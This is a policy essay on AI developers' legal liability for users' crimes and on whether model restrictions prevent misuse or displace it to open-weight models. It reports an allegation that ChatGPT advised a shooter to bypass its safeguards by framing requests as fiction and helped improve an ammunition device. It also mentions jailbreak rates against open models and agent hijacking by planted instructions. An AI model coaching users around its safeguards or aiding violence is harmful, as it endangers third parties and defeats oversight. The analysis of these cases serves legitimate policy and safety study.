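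Two Supreme Court rulings also help companies whose customers commit crimes. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law, arguing that the companies had aided the group by letting it use their services. The court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding a wrong requires conscious, culpable participation in it, and general knowledge that terrorists use a service is not enough.

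In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico argued that gun makers had aided dealers who illegally supplied Mexican drug cartels, which would have brought the case within an exception to the 2005 law. The court unanimously ruled that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this, because knowing that some dealers break the law and doing little about it is different from joining in their illegal sales.

Both rulings make it hard to claim that a developer aided a user's crime. They matter much less for negligence claims, because a company can be negligent without taking part in the crime. The comparison with Twitter is also imperfect, since the Islamic State wrote its own posts, whereas an AI model writes the answer that a criminal uses.

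### Lawsuits over violent crimes by chatbot users

By early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and deaths, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Many concern the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* (Global News) reports 37 claims over the shooting. British Columbia filed its own suit later in September.

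The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Among other things, they say the company failed to warn the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to do so, which OpenAI denies. The company says its reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

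American law rarely requires anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1976 for psychotherapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person. OpenAI argues that it has no such duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The argument is reasonable, because a chatbot company doesn't treat its users and the Tumbler Ridge shooter may not have named a target.

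The argument is much weaker against the other complaint, that ChatGPT helped the shooter, because helping is an act, not a failure to rescue. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fiction. ChatGPT also reportedly suggested improvements to a 3D-printed ammunition device.

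OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures suggest that the safeguards triggered often, but also that a single user had produced many warning signs.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases and also argues that they belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The requests were still pending in early December.

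Other suits raise similar questions:

- Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting there. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the latest step is a widow's reply that the First Amendment does not protect the company. A survivor filed a separate federal suit in August 2026.
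- First County Bank. This suit, filed in a California state court in December 2025, alleges that a chatbot reinforced a man's delusion that his mother was plotting to kill him, and that he then killed her.
- North Carolina. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a newer complaint that ChatGPT wrote a woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband.

These suits don't appear to have produced a ruling on whether a developer must pay for a user's crime. The nearest precedent is a case over a teenager's suicide, in which a federal judge in Florida let a negligence claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead in 2025. Ramakrishnan notes that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claim.

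### When the product is defective

Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, but in the United States it may offer victims little more than negligence law does. State courts haven't clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds that, since 1998, influential guidance for judges has called for weighing a design's risks against its usefulness to decide whether it is defective, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

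European victims have a clearer route to compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public has a right to expect or the law requires. The victim doesn't have to prove the company was careless.

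Under Article 13, the company still owes the victim full compensation when a defect and a third party cause harm together, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the third party. The directive's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, give the example of an outsider who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. This closely matches a hijacked agent, such as a home assistant that wipes a family's photos after reading a planted instruction.

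The case is harder when a user talks a chatbot into helping with a crime, because Article 13 applies only if the product was defective. Courts have to consider "reasonably foreseeable use", which the recitals describe partly as use resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and a poisoner's request is predictable but not lawful. The recitals also exclude information from what counts as a product, so a developer could argue that a recipe for poison is only information. The victim could reply that the defect is in the filter, which is software.

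The directive also compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and damage to data that they don't use for work at all. Financial loss or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. A pensioner who loses her savings to a romance scam therefore has no claim under the directive, and neither do the letting agency's tenants if a thief takes their deposits. US negligence law also excludes most purely financial losses, so neither law covers much of the fraud and surveillance that developers have reported. Victims may still have claims under other laws, such as those on data protection.

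Models already on the market, such as Fable 5.2, generally remain under the old 1985 directive until an update changes them substantially. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

### Safe harbours

Following the industry norm helps a company defend against a negligence claim, but the company can still lose. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found the owner careless because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

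A safe harbour changes this by protecting companies that meet a set standard. It can block a claim, cap the damages, or create a presumption that the company was careful, which the victim can try to rebut. Ohio has had a safe harbour for data breaches since 2018. A business that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has a defence against some claims that its security was inadequate.

The main argument for a safe harbour is that it gives firms certainty. As Fathom AI, a policy newsletter, points out, courts and juries usually decide what counts as reasonable care, and a small firm may be unable to afford the risk of guessing wrong.

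A safe harbour could also lead to better records. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A safe harbour could offset this by protecting only companies that test their safeguards, keep the results and report serious failures. Kierans and colleagues suggest linking certification to a cap on liability, as the United States has done for nuclear power since 1957. They acknowledge that a cap doesn't reduce the harm, so victims or taxpayers may have to pay for losses above the cap.

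The main argument against a safe harbour is that a fixed standard goes out of date as attackers adapt. For example, a safe harbour based on ready-made test prompts could have protected all four companies whose chatbots the GAO's investigators defeated. A safe harbour can also remove the developer's financial reason to improve its safeguards. Suppose a better filter would cost $1 million a year and prevent $3 million of harm that the developer would otherwise have to pay for. Buying the filter saves money, unless a safe harbour already protects the developer from those claims.

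A presumption of care avoids much of this problem if a victim can defeat it by proving that the company knew about a serious weakness and didn't fix it. The standard should also expire unless the regulator renews it. In the EU, however, Article 15 of the directive prevents national laws from limiting a company's liability to victims under it, so member states can't create a safe harbour against those claims.

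### A filter that met the industry norm

Suppose a developer's chemistry filter blocks 95% of the attacks in an industry-standard test. A man gets past it with a trick that has been online for three weeks and learns how to make a toxic gas. He injures his neighbour with it, and the neighbour's losses come to $2 million. The developer had known about the trick for two weeks but was waiting to fix it in its next scheduled update.

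In a US negligence case, the 95% score would help the developer, but a court could still find the delay careless. Suppose an immediate fix would have cost $50,000, including the cost of extra false blocks, and there was a 4% chance that waiting would lead to such an injury. Under Learned Hand's formula, the delay was careless because the expected loss of $80,000 was greater than the cost of the fix. The man's crime doesn't free the developer from liability, because the filter was meant to prevent such attacks. The neighbour also has to prove that the injury would not have happened without the AI's help. A log in which the man describes two months of failed attempts would be strong evidence of this.

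Under the EU directive, the neighbour has to prove that the system was less safe than the public has a right to expect. The public can't expect a perfect filter, but a court might well find that it can expect a developer to close a known, dangerous gap. If the developer controlled the updates, it can't defend itself by showing that the gap appeared after release. If the developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, the court presumes that the system was defective.

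Changing one fact at a time can change the likely result.

| Change | US negligence | EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody had discovered the trick | The neighbour probably loses | The developer escapes if it proves that the most advanced available knowledge could not have revealed the defect |
| The man would soon have found the recipe in a library | The neighbour probably loses | The court may presume that the defect caused the injury, but the developer can rebut this |
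| The man defrauded the neighbour instead | The neighbour usually loses | The directive does not cover the loss |
| A safe harbour protects every company that passes the test | The neighbour loses, or has to rebut a presumption of care | No effect |

Both routes depend heavily on the chat log. If the man used the model through a business with a zero data retention contract, the developer may have no log to disclose. EU courts can presume a defect when a product lacks logging that the law requires, but that presumption doesn't help the neighbour if no law required the developer to keep the conversation.

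## Whether restrictions prevent harm or move it elsewhere

If the developer in the last example had closed the gap in its filter before the man who wanted toxic gas found it, he might have given up, or he might have downloaded an open-weight model and asked it the same question. In the second case, the fix would have spared the developer a lawsuit but would not have protected the neighbour.

A restriction on an AI system is justified if five things are true:

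1. The misuse would do grave harm.
2. The restricted system makes the misuse noticeably more likely to succeed.
3. Wrongdoers can't easily get the same help elsewhere.
4. Lawful users lose less than potential victims gain.
5. Punishing offenders and protecting their targets wouldn't be enough.

The second and third premises are closely connected. In the earlier uplift example, attackers succeeded 2% of the time with AI and 0.5% of the time without it. If they would succeed 1.7% of the time with an open-weight model, denying them the hosted model lowers their success rate by 0.3 percentage points instead of 1.5, which is one fifth of the apparent benefit.

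### Weighing misuse against lawful use

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) divides misuse into a series of stages, the Misuse Chain. First, someone acquires the abilities they need, from AI and from elsewhere, and carries out the misuse. The misuse then causes harm, such as when a victim opens an email. Afterwards, other people respond, for example by prosecuting the offender. A government or company can intervene at any stage.

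Restricting an AI system means intervening at the first stage, when it is hardest to tell who means harm. Anderljung and Hazell therefore generally prefer later interventions. They would restrict a system's abilities when later interventions are inadequate, the harm is large and the restriction can be well targeted. They also favour early measures that make later ones work better, such as hidden marks that help social networks recognise AI-generated images.

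Almost any restriction also hinders some lawful use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They estimate it by multiplying two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses × average harm) / (number of lawful uses × average benefit)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught × average effect on them) / (share of lawful uses caught × average effect on them)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it destroys in lawful benefits, leaving aside the cost of running it. (Their prose defines targetedness the other way up at one point, but the equation only makes sense in this form.)

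Two of their case studies are toxin design and spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message tailored to one person. Misuse for toxin design is grave but rare, while spear phishing is common and usually does less harm. The figures below are invented, and misuse does $20 million of harm a year in both columns.

| | Toxin filter on a chemistry model | Phishing filter on a writing assistant |
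| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse per year | One attempt every ten years, at $200 million each | 1 million emails, at $20 each |
| Lawful use per year | 1 million uses, worth $10 each | 1 billion uses, worth $0.50 each |
| Value Ratio | 2 | 0.04 |
| Share caught | 80% of misuses, 1% of lawful uses | 50% of misuses, 5% of lawful uses |
| Effect on those caught | Harm falls by 50%; lawful users lose all the benefit | Harm falls by 10%; lawful users lose half the benefit |
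| Targetedness Ratio | 40 | 2 |
| Product | 80 | 0.08 |

If people blocked by a filter switch to another model, the filter prevents less harm, but this doesn't change whether either filter in these examples is worthwhile. The toxin filter would break even by preventing only 1/160 of the harm from the misuses it caught. The phishing filter would do more harm than good even if every criminal it caught gave up, because it would save $10 million and cost lawful users $12.5 million. Switching matters most in cases between these extremes, and hacking is probably one of them.

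Real toxins fit the five premises less well than the table suggests. In 2021, two researchers altered a drug-discovery model they had built from public data and software to look for poisonous molecules. It listed more than 40,000 in a few hours on a six-year-old laptop. Someone with their skills could do the same without any company's permission. Anderljung and Hazell still favour putting such models behind a hosted service with filters, logs and an approval process for researchers, because it is worth reducing the number of people who can cause that much harm. They add that controls on ingredients and on companies that make chemicals to order are probably more important, because the molecules have to be made before they can hurt anyone.

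They expect phishing to be stopped most effectively on the recipient's side, for example by software that warns an employee when a message comes from an address slightly different from a colleague's. A developer can still help by investigating accounts that keep producing such messages.

### How easily wrongdoers can switch

A developer can keep adding safeguards to a hosted model, but not to a copy that someone has downloaded or stolen. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer which releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could turn off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

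Many people can use models whose safeguards someone else has already removed. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted about 7,000 that had been retrained specifically to lack safeguards, according to Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025). Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) reports that the counter-terrorism group Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models. About a third of the responses would have given an attacker usable help, and the open models stripped of their safeguards complied with almost every request.

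Some open models have few effective safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its successor's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result is consistent with SaferAI's.

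So an outsider who switches will usually get an answer, though it may be worse. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model.

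Open models are further behind in hacking. In July, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models for the research group Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that the gap has broadly held. Kimi matched Mythos 5, a model from June, on three simulated networks.

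These figures depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months when the questions were public but eight to ten months when they were private. The difference may arise because developers can train, deliberately or not, on questions that are already online. Private tests are probably a better guide to how a model would perform on a crime that no test covers.

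Price does not stop attackers from switching to open models. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. The largest open models need more computing power than most people own, so a criminal may have to rent machines from a cloud host that checks its customers. This obstacle is temporary, because models small enough for a consumer's graphics card catch up with a given frontier model within a year or less, according to a 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

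Criminals still go to great trouble to use hosted models. Those who had broken into hotel-booking platforms attacked roughly thirty AI companies to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and the French-speaking hacktivist relied on stolen keys. These efforts make little sense if a free downloadable model works as well. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which sees the criminals who want Claude but not those who are satisfied with GLM, so it shows only that the third premise is partly true for at least some attackers.

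### What a delay can buy

If a hosted model's safeguards hold, they keep its abilities from most outsiders until an open model catches up. On current figures, this delay is around three months for general ability and six or seven months for hacking. Whether such a short delay prevents much harm depends on how defenders use it.

The best example is Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. The project's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model that Fasano and colleagues consider similarly capable. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.3 can't exploit flaws that the software's owners have already fixed, so part of the harm has been permanently prevented.

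A simple model shows how much depends on the defenders' speed. Suppose they can use a new ability from the first day and halve the number of exposed targets every T months, while attackers get the ability after a delay of D months and do harm in proportion to the targets still exposed. Compared with no delay, the share of total harm avoided is

1 − 2^(−D/T)

| Time defenders need to halve the exposure | Harm avoided by a 3-month delay | Harm avoided by a 6-month delay |
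| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 50% | 75% |
| 2 years | 8% | 16% |
| 10 years | 2% | 3% |

The first row might describe a web browser that updates itself, and the second a hospital with old equipment. Protecting a population against engineered diseases may be closer to the third, because it requires new vaccines, better ventilation and stockpiles of masks. A short delay therefore prevents the smallest share of harm where the harm would be greatest, although preventing 3% of a catastrophe would still avert a lot of harm.

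Even for browsers, fixes reach users more slowly than in the first row. Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a fix before users receive it, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped. The model produced working attacks against six recent releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Finding 10,000 flaws is of limited use if attackers can locate them from the published fixes weeks before users get those fixes. Software makers can shorten this gap by shipping fixes sooner, or by keeping the code private until they ship.

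Finding flaws faster also puts pressure on the people who fix them. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities that strained emergency security teams. Lambert thinks this "seems like the system working", because more people and money are now going into repairs. Black October also suggests that defenders had not finished their repairs when their head start ended.

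### Safeguards that stay with the weights

Developers can't recall a model once it is published, so the most useful safeguards are those that still work when outsiders have the weights. One is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, with and without material relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag possibly dangerous documents, then a classifier to decide which of those to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The models trained on the filtered text did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects.

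The researchers then simulated an attack by retraining the filtered models on biothreat text. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps (slight weight adjustments, each made after a batch of examples) on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by earlier methods could withstand. Ordinary refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in the model, is much weaker.

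Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the model's training data. The harder part for an attacker may be finding that much relevant text. This makes the method promising against a lone novice but much less so against a state laboratory, which has its own experts and documents.

Filtering also leaves models able to use dangerous information that someone supplies. A user who gives the model papers containing it, or a search tool that can find them, restores part of what the filter removed. This gap matters more as models become agents.

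Filtering also depends on labelling billions of documents correctly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce that dependence in *Beyond Data Filtering*. During training, they directed what the model learned from biology articles into a reserved set of parameters, then deleted those parameters. What the model learned from unlabelled biology text tended to go there too, so labelling errors did less damage than in ordinary filtering. Restoring the deleted knowledge took an attacker seven times as many retraining steps as restoring knowledge removed from a finished model by a standard method. Their models were small and trained on Wikipedia, so it is uncertain how the method would work on a model as large as Kimi.

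Others have tried to make a finished model resist retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated retraining attacks during training and adjusted the model until the attacks no longer restored the forbidden abilities. They reported resistance to hundreds of steps of retraining. Other researchers later found that small changes to the attack could defeat this kind of protection. Casper estimated in 2025 that current techniques withstand a couple of hundred steps at best and that curating the training data improves resistance about tenfold. The first figure is far below the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, so it probably refers to methods applied after training.

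Data filtering suits biology better than most other subjects, because relatively few documents explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous and most users never need them. Hacking is harder to filter out, because models learn to attack and repair software largely from the same code and bug reports. Filtering out phishing would mean removing the ability to write a convincing letter. Filtering is therefore most useful against biological misuse, where a short delay helps least, so a sensible policy would use both filtering and delay.

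Filtering training data works only if every developer near the frontier does it. If nine companies filter their data and the tenth publishes an unfiltered model of similar ability, an attacker will use the tenth. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with openness depending on evidence of safety. A company might first host a model, then share the weights with approved researchers, and publish them only after testers had tried and failed to retrain it for weapons work. No single government can impose such a system on both Kimi's developer in China and Amazon in the United States.

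### Theft and the sites that host models

Anyone who steals a closed model's weights eliminates the lag and escapes the filters, identity checks and monitoring.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways of stealing weights and describes five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the model. At one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte model takes more than 11 days, which gives a monitor a good chance of noticing. Developers can also keep fewer copies and give fewer employees access to them. None of these defences prevents distillation, which needs only the model's answers, so developers have to detect it by monitoring accounts.

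A law could also require sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, to check who uploads the most capable models, remove versions made for plainly criminal purposes, and keep a record of who published them. Image models trained to produce child sexual abuse material are the easiest case, because the material has no lawful use and offenders prefer open models that run offline, where nobody moderates them.

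The 7,000 models without safeguards are harder to deal with. Many people download such models because an ordinary one won't write a violent scene for a novel, and most of the models are far too weak to help with a weapon. Requiring sites to remove all of them would burden novelists while doing little to stop terrorists. It would make more sense to require removal only of models above a set level of ability in biology or hacking. Even then, people could share the files privately after a site removed them. Removal would still reduce casual misuse, because it makes a model harder to find and most would-be offenders aren't very persistent.

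### The case for leaving general tools open

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences belong outside the model. If they are right, the alternative to restriction is to punish harmful acts, protect the targets, and let people use general-purpose tools freely.

Part of the argument for protecting targets is that it works against every attacker. A hospital that repairs its software is safer from attackers who use Claude, a private copy of Kimi or no AI at all, whereas a filter on Claude protects the hospital only from people who would have used Claude. If money and attention are limited, repairing the software is a better use of them.

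Restrictions also burden honest users such as penetration testers, and open models have lawful uses that a hosted service can't easily replace. AISI lists several, including keeping sensitive data in-house, adapting a model to a special task, and relying on a model that its developer can't alter or withdraw. A small clinic can also use an open model to look for flaws in its own systems without waiting for approval from a vetting programme.

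Narayanan and Kapoor are also concerned that keeping powerful AI in a few hands requires close surveillance of everyone else and gives a few companies and governments great power over who may use it. It also leaves society brittle, because if everyone's safety depends on the weights never leaking, one leak is a disaster that nobody has prepared for.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides preparation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. Against fraud that uses AI to imitate a manager's voice, a heavy sentence may discourage some criminals, the company can defend itself by requiring staff to ring back before paying, and insurance can cover the loss. Remedies can also encourage defence. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of American credit cards, where the law limits a cardholder's loss from fraud to $50,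 which gives banks a reason to invest in security.

For rare, grave harms, the argument depends on society adapting in time. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a reason to expect this: AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, so the first AI-assisted attack should be small, and governments would then crack down hard. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

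### How far the objection succeeds

The objection that restrictions only move harm elsewhere seems right for fraud, phishing and propaganda. These misuses are common, the AI output often looks like honest work, and banks, email providers and social networks can act on better information than a developer has. Developers should still close accounts that are plainly running scams, but this is unlikely to reduce total fraud very much.

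This argument is much weaker for biological and chemical weapons. Adaptation is slow there, as the last row of the delay table shows, and punishment does little to deter an attacker who is willing to die. There may also be no small early attack to serve as a warning. If someone attempts a biological attack once every three years on average, at random, and AI goes from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold in 18 months, the chance that nobody makes an attempt in those 18 months is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Astral Codex Ten calls this the strongest counterargument to its own position but considers it the less likely outcome. A small early attack becomes more likely if AI tempts more people to try.

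*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram has already integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. This fits CSIS's picture of gradual change, but it also means that groups with lethal aims are getting practice with AI.

Restriction and adaptation depend on each other most in hacking. The repairs made under Glasswing were the kind of adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and a restriction gave defenders time to make them. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions, and Anderljung co-wrote both papers. The remaining disagreement is about how long to restrict a model and who should get early access. Once open models catch up, a restriction mostly inconveniences lawful users, because attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. For example, a developer has little reason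 to keep blocking ordinary programmers from looking for flaws in their own code once an open model can find the same flaws.

### Predictions that could settle it

Supporters and critics of restrictions can both explain almost any outcome at present. If no catastrophe happens, supporters can credit the restrictions and critics can say the danger was exaggerated. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Juelich and two colleagues, October 2026) tries to improve on this. It examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur.

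Dividing responsibility this way is useful because each group controls a different step. A developer decides what to leave out of the training data and whether to publish the weights. A distributor decides whether to keep offering a version whose safeguards have been removed. A government can require tests before release or require synthetic DNA sellers to screen their orders. After an attack, investigators could ask which of these steps would have stopped it, instead of simply blaming the company whose name was on the model.

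An attacker's own history would be the most informative evidence of whether restrictions just make attackers switch models. If a hosted model refused him and he got what he needed from an open one the same afternoon, the refusal achieved nothing. If he spent months failing with open models before getting past a hosted model's filters, the restriction was worth having and should have been stronger. Attackers who gave up after a refusal would be the best evidence for restrictions, but they are rarely noticed. Researchers could look for them in the logs of hosted services by checking how many people with a clearly dangerous aim stop asking after the first refusal, though the logs wouldn't show whether those people gave up or downloaded an open model such as Kimi.
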